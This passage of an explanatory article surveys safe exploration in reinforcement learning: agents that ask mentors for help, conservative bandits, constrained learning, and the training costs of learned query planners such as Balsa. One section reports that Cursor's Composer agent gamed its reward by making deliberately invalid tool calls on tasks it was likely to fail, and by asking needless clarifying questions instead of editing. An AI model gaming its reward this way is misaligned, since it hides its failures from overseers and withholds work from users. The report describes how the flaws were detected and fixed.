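Step 3 is the main part of the argument. Suppose an agent has pressed a red button ten times and never presses it again. Another possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but would give the maximum reward forever after the eleventh press. The agent is not optimal in that environment, because it misses out on this reward by never pressing the button again. This contradicts step 1. The agent does lose reward by not pressing, because its actual rewards stay below the maximum under the "no heaven" assumption.

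If step 4 is false, the agent has lost every means of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly reach this state without losing much of its power to act. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program. For a narrow agent, this outcome may be what the operator wants. The theorem applies to any event, including the deletion of a customer's records, and a query planner working on a read-only snapshot cannot delete those records however long it explores.

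The standard in step 1 measures the agent from its current position, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as a trapped agent can. This makes the standard weaker than it may sound, but it is still the easiest premise to reject, since few engineers need an agent that accounts for the eleventh press. Cohen and colleagues also conclude that researchers need a different goal for dangerous environments. They point to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their probability and may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

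In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. Once that action has failed at step 100, another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying it.

The theorem also describes only what happens in the limit, so it doesn't show how soon harm would occur. An agent with few dangerous options could run for years without harm.

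### Asking for help

An agent that stops exploring may miss much better actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one or by asking someone who knows.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of deferring falls to zero. However, Mentee reasons about every computable environment, which no real computer can do exactly.

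Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid that calculation. Their agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An average would be misleading, because a 0.1% risk per step seems small but leaves only a 0.0045% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. They show that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. With further assumptions, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor fall to zero.

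The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. Before acting, the agent searches its records for a similar state in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. If it finds one, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does as the mentor would. An agent that maintains databases might delete an unused column because the mentor once did so in a nearly identical table, but ask first if the table is unlike any it has seen. The agent also occasionally asks at random, to keep improving its policy.

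The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- A mentor is available at every step and answers before the agent acts. The guarantee compares the agent only with the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be just as careless.
- Advice carries over between similar states. The loss from using the mentor's answer for a different state is at most a constant times the distance between the two.
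- The agent knows a class of possible policies that is simple enough to learn.
- The agent observes the whole state and measures similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

The number of questions can also be very large, growing in proportion to *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent existing data at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

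An agent with no mentor to ask can sometimes do nothing instead. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent with a policy that works in familiar situations. In each round, the agent can follow the policy, which earns at most 1 point but may lose any amount, or abstain and earn nothing. They assume that similar situations bring similar rewards. For example, if the policy earns 1 point in a familiar situation and the reward can fall by at most 2 points per unit of distance from it, the worst loss is 1 point at a distance of 1 and 199 points at a distance of 100.

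The agent therefore follows the policy only within a trusted region, and stops following it wherever it has evidence of harm. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead, so the agent accepts some losses to learn. If every situation it meets is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can learn safely, because abstaining gives no information and any trial could be a disaster.

### Language-model agents that learn from live use

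Users also correct language-model agents, but usually after the agent has acted. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses these reactions to train two of its models.

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

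0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward on average by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The training method needs users' reactions to the current version's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each version before it can train the next. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones. An unwanted suggestion is only a brief distraction, so a bad version of Tab can do little damage in two hours.

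Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, so its mistakes can be more serious. Cursor also trains it in simulated coding environments, but finds users much harder to simulate than computers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. The cycle takes about five hours. In a controlled comparison, edits by the newly trained version stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

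Composer learned to exploit two flaws in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Discarding cut-off attempts can encourage rambling for the same reason.

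The other flaw was that Composer could lose reward for making a bad edit but not for making no edit. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, which had not discouraged unnecessary questions enough. Plaut and colleagues' agent also asks when it is unsure, but they treat keeping the number of questions low as a separate goal.

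Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because users who want their work done are less forgiving than a benchmark. The clarifying questions only partly support this, because stopping them took monitoring and a new reward. Tests and monitoring protect only users of later versions. They can't restore a file that Composer damaged in the past five hours, so programmers still have to review its edits and keep earlier copies of their code.

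*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains personal assistants while people use them. In the paper's tests, the system updated the model after every 16 samples. A judge model reads what follows each response, such as the user's reply or a tool's output, and rates the response as good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a correction, for example that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge condenses it into a hint. The system then calculates how likely each word of the response would have been if the agent had seen the hint, and trains the agent towards those probabilities. Judging and training run separately, so users never have to wait for an update.

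The system has two main safeguards to keep training stable. It picks the hint that changes the model's most likely words least, and it caps how strongly any one word can affect the update. In a separate experiment with tools, responses still kept getting longer. By the end, 20% hit the length limit, compared with 50% when the researchers removed the cap.

In the personal-assistant tests, another language model simulated the users, whose tasks came from a set of school mathematics problems. One simulated user was a student who wanted homework that did not look AI-written. A model shared by three simulated users took an average of 10.3 sessions to learn their preferences. With a separate model for each user, learning took 15.0 sessions, about the same as with two methods that store notes on each user and leave the model unchanged. A bad note is also easier to remove than a bad model update.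 No real person relied on these assistants, so the tests measure how quickly a model adapts but not how much harm it might do while learning.

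## What safety costs in learning speed

Safer exploration can require more trials without taking more time. The most informative trials are often the risky ones, so an agent restricted from them can learn less per trial and need more trials. But operators pay for machines by the hour, so learning per hour matters more to them. Learning per trial is a good substitute for that measure only when good and bad trials take about the same time.

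### Trials per hour

Yang and colleagues report that Balsa matched PostgreSQL on the Join Order Benchmark after about 3,200 plans, and on TPC-H, another standard set of database queries, after about 700. Both took about an hour and a half, even though TPC-H needed fewer plans, because its queries run about five times as long on average.

Suppose a bold agent's plans take 2 seconds 95% of the time and an hour the other 5%, for an average of 182 seconds. A cautious agent avoids the hour-long plans and averages 2 seconds. It can run 91 plans in the time the bold agent takes, on average, to run one, so it learns faster unless the bold agent learns more than 91 times as much from each plan.

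A 60-second timeout cuts the bold agent's average sharply, to 4.9 seconds. The bold agent now learns faster than the cautious one if it learns more than about 2.5 times as much from each plan. An operator who already has a good timeout therefore gains less speed from cautious exploration.

Risky trials are not always informative. Balsa produced slower plans when it explored with random joins than when it didn't explore at all. A restriction can also speed up learning by leaving fewer bad options to try. The commercial database in Yang and colleagues' tests accepts fewer plan shapes than PostgreSQL, which leaves about a thousandth as many plans for an average query. Balsa needed about 60% fewer plans to match that database's planner than to match PostgreSQL's, and did so about half an hour sooner. The two planners differ in quality, though, so the restriction may not explain all of the difference.

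The original argument is stronger where bad trials are short. When a simulated robot falls over, its trial ends early, so preventing falls doesn't leave time for more trials. Preventing falls might leave more time with a real robot, if someone has to pick it up after each one.

*Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025) tests a case in which trials take about the same time whatever the agent does. The agent tunes an electric vehicle's heat pump by choosing how far below its condensing temperature the refrigerant should cool. Each trial takes about five minutes because the agent can't measure how well the system works until it settles. The pressure must stay below 21 bar.

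Garg and colleagues used simulation to compare a safe method with two methods that ignore the pressure limit. The safe method starts from a setting known to be safe, takes smaller steps as the pressure rises, and stops when the pressure comes within 1 bar of the limit.

| Method | Trials | Total time | Distance from best setting | Kept within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | 18 | 1.5 hours | 0.3 °C | Yes |
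| Always trying the most uncertain setting | 22 | 1.83 hours | 0.5 °C | No |
| Random settings | 25 | 2.08 hours | 0.2 °C | No |

The safe method was the fastest, probably in part because it had a smaller range to search. Settings above 25 °C broke the pressure limit, but the other two methods searched up to 40 °C. The comparison also gives only one result per method, and a random search could easily take more or less time if repeated.

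Keeping a 1-bar safety margin reduced the agent's reward by only 0.1% in this test. At the best setting, 24 °C, the pressure was within the limit but less than 1 bar from it, so the agent stopped at 23.7 °C. In another test, on a real vehicle in a test chamber, the best setting was well away from the limit. The agent kept the pressure within bounds in both tests and ended within 2% of the best possible result.

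### The price of never falling behind

Theorists have calculated how much safety slows learning in *bandit problems*, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website without ever falling more than 10% behind the current version's revenue.

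Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the arm with the highest plausible reward. It then adds up pessimistic estimates of everything it has earned, including from this choice. If the total is at least (1 − *α*) times what the default arm would have earned, it plays the new arm. Otherwise it plays the default and builds up spare reward. With high probability, the constraint holds in every round and the regret is at most a constant times:

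√(*nKL*) + *KL*/(*αμ*₀)

*n* is the number of rounds, *K* the number of new arms, and *μ*₀ the default's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. *L* grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The first term is the regret of an ordinary algorithm with no safety constraint. The second is the regret that the constraint adds, which hardly grows over time but doubles when the operator halves the tolerated loss *α*.

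The table gives both terms for ten new arms and a default that earns 0.5. It leaves out the constants and *L*, so only the comparison between columns is meaningful.

| Rounds | Ordinary regret | Extra regret if *α* is 10% | Extra regret if *α* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

A 10% constraint adds 2% to the regret over ten million rounds but triples it over a thousand. With a 1% constraint, the extra regret term exceeds all the reward available in a thousand rounds, so the agent may hardly explore in that time.

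How the agent meets the constraint can affect regret more than the constraint itself. A simpler method plays the default until it has built up enough margin to cover the worst possible losses of an ordinary algorithm, and only then starts to explore. This multiplies the regret by 1/(*αμ*₀), or 20 in the example with a 10% constraint. Over ten million rounds, the regret is 200,000, compared with 10,200 for Conservative UCB.

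Wu, Shariff and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra regret in the worst case. With enough rounds, any algorithm that meets the constraint will, for some set of arms, have regret of at least √(*Kn*)/7.2 or *K*/(51.5*αμ*₀), whichever is larger. This is true even if the constraint applies only to the final total.

The worst case arises when the default is clearly worse than the best arm. If the default earns 0.50 and the best arm 0.51, each round on the default loses only 0.01, so the agent loses little by playing it to build up a reserve of reward. The loss is larger if the rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. The extra term is then proportional to 1/(*αμ*₀)², and it is unclear whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

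The loss from a safety constraint also depends on other assumptions. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the agent can predict an option's reward from its features, and the loss from the constraint doesn't grow with time. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) replaces the percentage with a limit on the expected total shortfall, which may grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. It warns that a guarantee proved for one kind of constraint may not apply to another.

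All these results count rounds and treat each as equally long, so for a query planner they leave out the time an agent saves by avoiding slow plans.

### Limits in an unknown place

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies an agent that doesn't know which actions are safe. For example, an electricity company might use prices to steer demand without knowing which prices would overload the grid.

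An action is a list of numbers *x*, such as the price in each district. Its expected loss is *μ* · *x*, where *μ* is a list that the agent has to learn. The safety limit depends on the same unknown list:

*μ* · *Bx* ≤ *c*

The agent is given *B* and *c*, and the limit applies in every round. The algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first tries random actions from a small set that is safe whatever *μ* is. It then picks the action with the lowest plausible loss among those that are safe under every value of *μ* that fits the data.

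Its regret over *T* rounds depends on where the best safe action lies. If the agent knows that this action is a certain distance inside the safety limit, the regret grows with √*T*, as it would without a limit. If the action lies exactly on the limit, the guarantee weakens to *T*^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bounds are 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

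A rough calculation explains the larger figure. After *m* random actions, the agent's estimate of the limit is off by about 1/√*m*, so the agent has to keep a margin of about that size from the limit. If *m* is 10,000, the agent may lose 10,000 points during the random phase. It then loses about 0.01 points in each of the remaining 990,000 rounds, or roughly another 10,000. A shorter random phase would require a wider margin, and a longer one would delay the useful actions. If the best action is already farther from the limit than the margin requires, the second loss disappears.

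*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) describes a different algorithm that, after some changes, has regret proportional to √*T* log *T* in this setting. The *T*^(2/3) growth in regret may therefore be due more to Safe-LUCB's method than to the safety limit.

In larger tasks, each action also affects the next state. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many samples an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy that keeps a separate cost within a limit. Up to constants and logarithms, the answer is:

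small violations allowed: *SA* / ((1 − *γ*)³*ε*²)

no violations allowed: *SA* / ((1 − *γ*)⁵*ε*²*ζ*²)

*S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *γ* is the discount factor, and *ε* is how far the policy may fall short of the best one. *ζ* measures how far inside the limit the safest possible policy stays.

The first formula is the same as for a task without a cost limit, so a limit that the policy may slightly exceed requires no extra samples. A strict limit can require many more. If the safest policy's margin is 10% of the largest possible total cost, the agent needs 100 times as many samples. With a margin of 1%, it needs 10,000 times as many. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the second formula, so a better algorithm can't eliminate this increase in general.

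The samples here come from a simulator that the agent can query for any state and action, and the limit applies only to the final policy. The extra samples are therefore needed to estimate the policy's cost precisely enough. An agent that also had to stay within the limit while learning on a live system could need even more.

### When bad results arrive late

The bandit results above assume that the agent sees each reward immediately. If rewards are delayed for reasons unrelated to their value, those that have arrived are still a fair sample. With query plans, the sample is biased because the bad rewards arrive last.

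Suppose one kind of plan always takes 3 seconds. Another takes 1 second 90% of the time and two hours otherwise, so it averages 721 seconds. An agent starts 100 plans of each kind on separate machines and checks them after a minute. The 100 results for the first kind average 3 seconds, and the roughly 90 available results for the second average 1 second. If the agent ignores the missing results, it will choose the second kind, even though it is much slower on average.

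*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) studies delays that depend on the reward. Its algorithm keeps two estimates for each arm, an optimistic one that counts every missing result as the best possible reward and a pessimistic one that counts it as the worst. It drops an arm only when the arm's optimistic estimate is below another arm's pessimistic one. The delays add to the regret instead of multiplying it, and the amount added depends on how long most results take to arrive, so a few extremely late ones have little effect.

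The closer two arms are in average reward, the more results the agent has to wait for. If one arm earns 0.6 on average and the other 0.5, the agent may be unable to tell which is better while 5% of each arm's results are missing, because in the worst case the better arm's pessimistic estimate and the other arm's optimistic estimate are both 0.55.

A planner can do better than this, because the time an unfinished plan has already run is a lower bound on its latency. In the example, once the ten unfinished plans have run for 21 seconds, the second kind's average latency is at least 3 seconds. A timeout at that point would give the agent enough evidence to prefer the first kind, without the two-hour wait.

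### Recommending items that nobody has tried

The slowdown from safety is easier to see when all trials are equally long and old data contain no information about the new options. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) studies recommender systems to which a company keeps adding items. A new policy has to earn at least 95% of what the current one earns, with high probability.

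A policy trained on logs from a simulated film service kept to the limit but hardly ever recommended a new film, even when the current policy was far worse than picking films at random. The logs contained no recommendations of new films, and so no evidence that recommending them was safe.

Their second method, DEPSUE, releases the policy in stages. If an early version earns more than the limit requires, later versions can use the surplus to try more new items. Conservative bandits also save up a surplus for exploration, but with DEPSUE the company has to update its system only a few times.

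Kiyohara and colleagues tested DEPSUE on a collection of about 20,000 labelled documents. The agent picks a label for each document and is more likely to earn a reward if the label fits. Of the 10,000 labels, 2,000 are new. The table gives averages over 30 runs, with reward as a percentage of the current policy's.

| Method | Reward, poor current policy | New items shown | Reward, near-optimal current policy | New items shown |
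|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from logs with no safety limit | 84% | 16.7% | 56% | 13.1% |
| Current policy, plus a random new item 5% of the time | 99% | 5.0% | 98% | 5.0% |
| DEPSUE, 1 stage | 109% | 9.1% | 104% | 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, 2 stages | 106% | 10.0% | 103% | 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, 5 stages | 103% | 10.8% | 97% | 2.4% |

Without a safety limit, the agent showed the most new items but fell below 95% in every run. DEPSUE did well when the current policy was poor, because it could easily build up a surplus and use it to show new items. When the current policy was near-optimal, there was little surplus to use, and the five-stage version showed fewer new items than the simple 5% rule, earned slightly less, and broke the limit in 2 of the 30 runs.

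The experiment measured how often the agent showed new items, but not how much it learned from them. It also had no real users, who might lose patience with bad recommendations or come to value variety.

### When only the best plan counts

Regret adds up the losses from every trial, which makes sense if users experience each one. For a search on a copy of the database, Tao and colleagues instead measure the total time the plans run, counting a stopped plan up to its time limit, and the latency of the fastest plan that finished. They aim to minimize that latency while keeping the total time below a budget.

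A timeout is still valuable under this definition because it saves part of the budget for other plans. *Learned Query Superoptimization* (Marcus, 2023), which proposed this kind of search earlier, argues that the search can do without many of the safeguards in other learned planners because it measures a plan's speed before any user depends on the plan.

Judging a search only by its best plan makes sense when the agent can work on a copy, the query will run many more times, and the plan stays good long enough. Marcus found plenty of repetition in a year of query logs from a large company. Nearly 11,000 query templates, which are queries with blanks for values such as dates, were in use for between six months and a year. Half of them ran more than about 108,600 times, and together they took up 31% of the system's computing time. But the best plan for a template can depend on the values in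 the blanks, so a plan that is best for one run may not be best for another.

Tao and colleagues tested how long plans stay good. They searched for plans on a 2017 version of a database from the programming site Stack Overflow and ran them on the 2019 version, which was about 25% larger. Most did about as well as plans from a new search on the 2019 data. But the slowest of the old plans became much slower, so an operator should still check stored plans periodically.

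Regret remains the better measure for an agent that has to learn on the live system, because a customer who waits two minutes for a page doesn't benefit from a faster plan that the agent finds an hour later. It is also the better measure for machines that nobody can copy, such as the research engine, because each bad trial wears out or endangers the only one available.

### What Balsa's learning time buys

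Balsa, which was designed to do well on total latency, matched PostgreSQL on the Join Order Benchmark after 1.4 hours of training and reached its best performance after about four to five hours. An operator who already has PostgreSQL benefits only after the first 1.4 hours, because the agent needs that long to catch up.

PostgreSQL needs 115 seconds to run the 94 training queries once. By the end of training, the queries ran 2.1 times as fast with Balsa's plans, taking about 55 seconds and saving 60 seconds per run. Training took five hours, or 18,000 seconds, so it takes about 300 runs to save as much time as the training used. Balsa used 2.5 machines on average, and counting the time on all of them raises the figure to about 750 runs. That many runs would take about a month if the queries run every hour, or two years if they run once a night.

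Each extra hour of learning on one machine adds about 60 runs to the number needed to break even, or 150 on 2.5 machines. If a safety measure adds an hour of training on one machine and the system runs its queries hourly, the operator waits two and a half more days to break even. The half hour or so in the simulator adds another 30 runs.

The figure of 750 may be too high, because some machines are idle while the agent waits for the last plans of a round. When Yang and colleagues trained Balsa with a single machine running queries, the agent reached its best performance in less than ten hours, which corresponds to at most 600 runs.

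The result also depends heavily on the queries. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the benchmark's 19 slowest queries kept out of training, and again with TPC-H.

| Training queries | PostgreSQL's time | Speed-up with Balsa | Time saved per run | Runs to repay five hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join Order Benchmark, random selection | 115 s | 2.1 times | 60 s | 300 |
| Join Order Benchmark without the slowest queries | 44 s | 1.3 times | 10 s | 1,800 |
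| TPC-H | 452 s | 1.1 times | 41 s | 440 |

Without the slowest queries, it takes six times as many runs for the time saved to make up for the time spent training, because there is much less time to save. The TPC-H figure is rough because a small rounding error in the speed-up changes it a lot, and because Balsa finished learning the TPC-H queries sooner.

These calculations assume that the data stay the same, but Yang and colleagues suggest retraining Balsa when the data change. If an operator retrained it weekly, a set of queries that runs hourly would run only 168 times between trainings, too few to save the five hours that training takes. Tao and colleagues' results with old plans suggest that most systems would not need to retrain so often.

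A more restricted agent can provide much of the same benefit. *Bao*, an earlier system, leaves the planning to PostgreSQL and only chooses which methods to switch off for each query. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Bao made the training queries 1.6 times as fast, compared with 2.1 for Balsa. On new queries, Bao was slightly ahead when they were selected at random (1.8 against 1.7) but behind when they were the 19 slowest (1.1 against 1.3).

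Balsa also learned much faster than Yang and colleagues' own version of Neo, the agent that starts from an expert's plans. Balsa completed 100 rounds in 2.6 hours, while the Neo version took about 25 hours. Much of the difference comes from how the two agents update their networks, rather than from Balsa's timeouts and cautious exploration. After every round, Neo discards its network and trains a new one on all the data collected so far, which takes longer each time. Balsa keeps its network and trains it only on data from the latest round. When Yang and colleagues gave Balsa Neo's retraining method and changed nothing else, it took 2.1 times as long to match PostgreSQL.

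### Outside tests of Balsa

The break-even figures rely on the speed-up that Balsa's developers measured, and later tests by others were less favourable. Balsa usually performed worse than PostgreSQL in Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, and it failed to beat PostgreSQL on most of the queries in *RELOAD*. If an operator gets similar results, training will never save as much time as it took, however often the queries run.

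Lehmann and colleagues counted planning time, which may explain part of the disagreement. Balsa takes up to a quarter of a second to plan a query, or up to 23.5 seconds for all 94. Subtracting 23.5 seconds from the 60 seconds saved raises the break-even point from 300 runs to about 490. The actual increase is smaller because PostgreSQL also takes time to plan, and an operator who stores the plans for repeated queries avoids it.

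Tao and colleagues tested Balsa as an offline search method, with 4,000 plan runs for each query. BayesQO found larger improvements on every query set they compared, although the difference was small on one. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because Balsa is designed to keep total latency low and sometimes reruns a plan already found to be good. They stored the results so that these repeats would not use up database time.

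Results varied widely between queries. On one query, BayesQO found a faster plan than the best PostgreSQL could produce with some of its methods switched off, but Balsa and a random search never did. On another, all three found equally fast plans, but BayesQO took much longer than the other two. On a third, every method found a plan that runs in 2 milliseconds, and Balsa took the longest because it kept returning to its best known plan instead of trying new ones.
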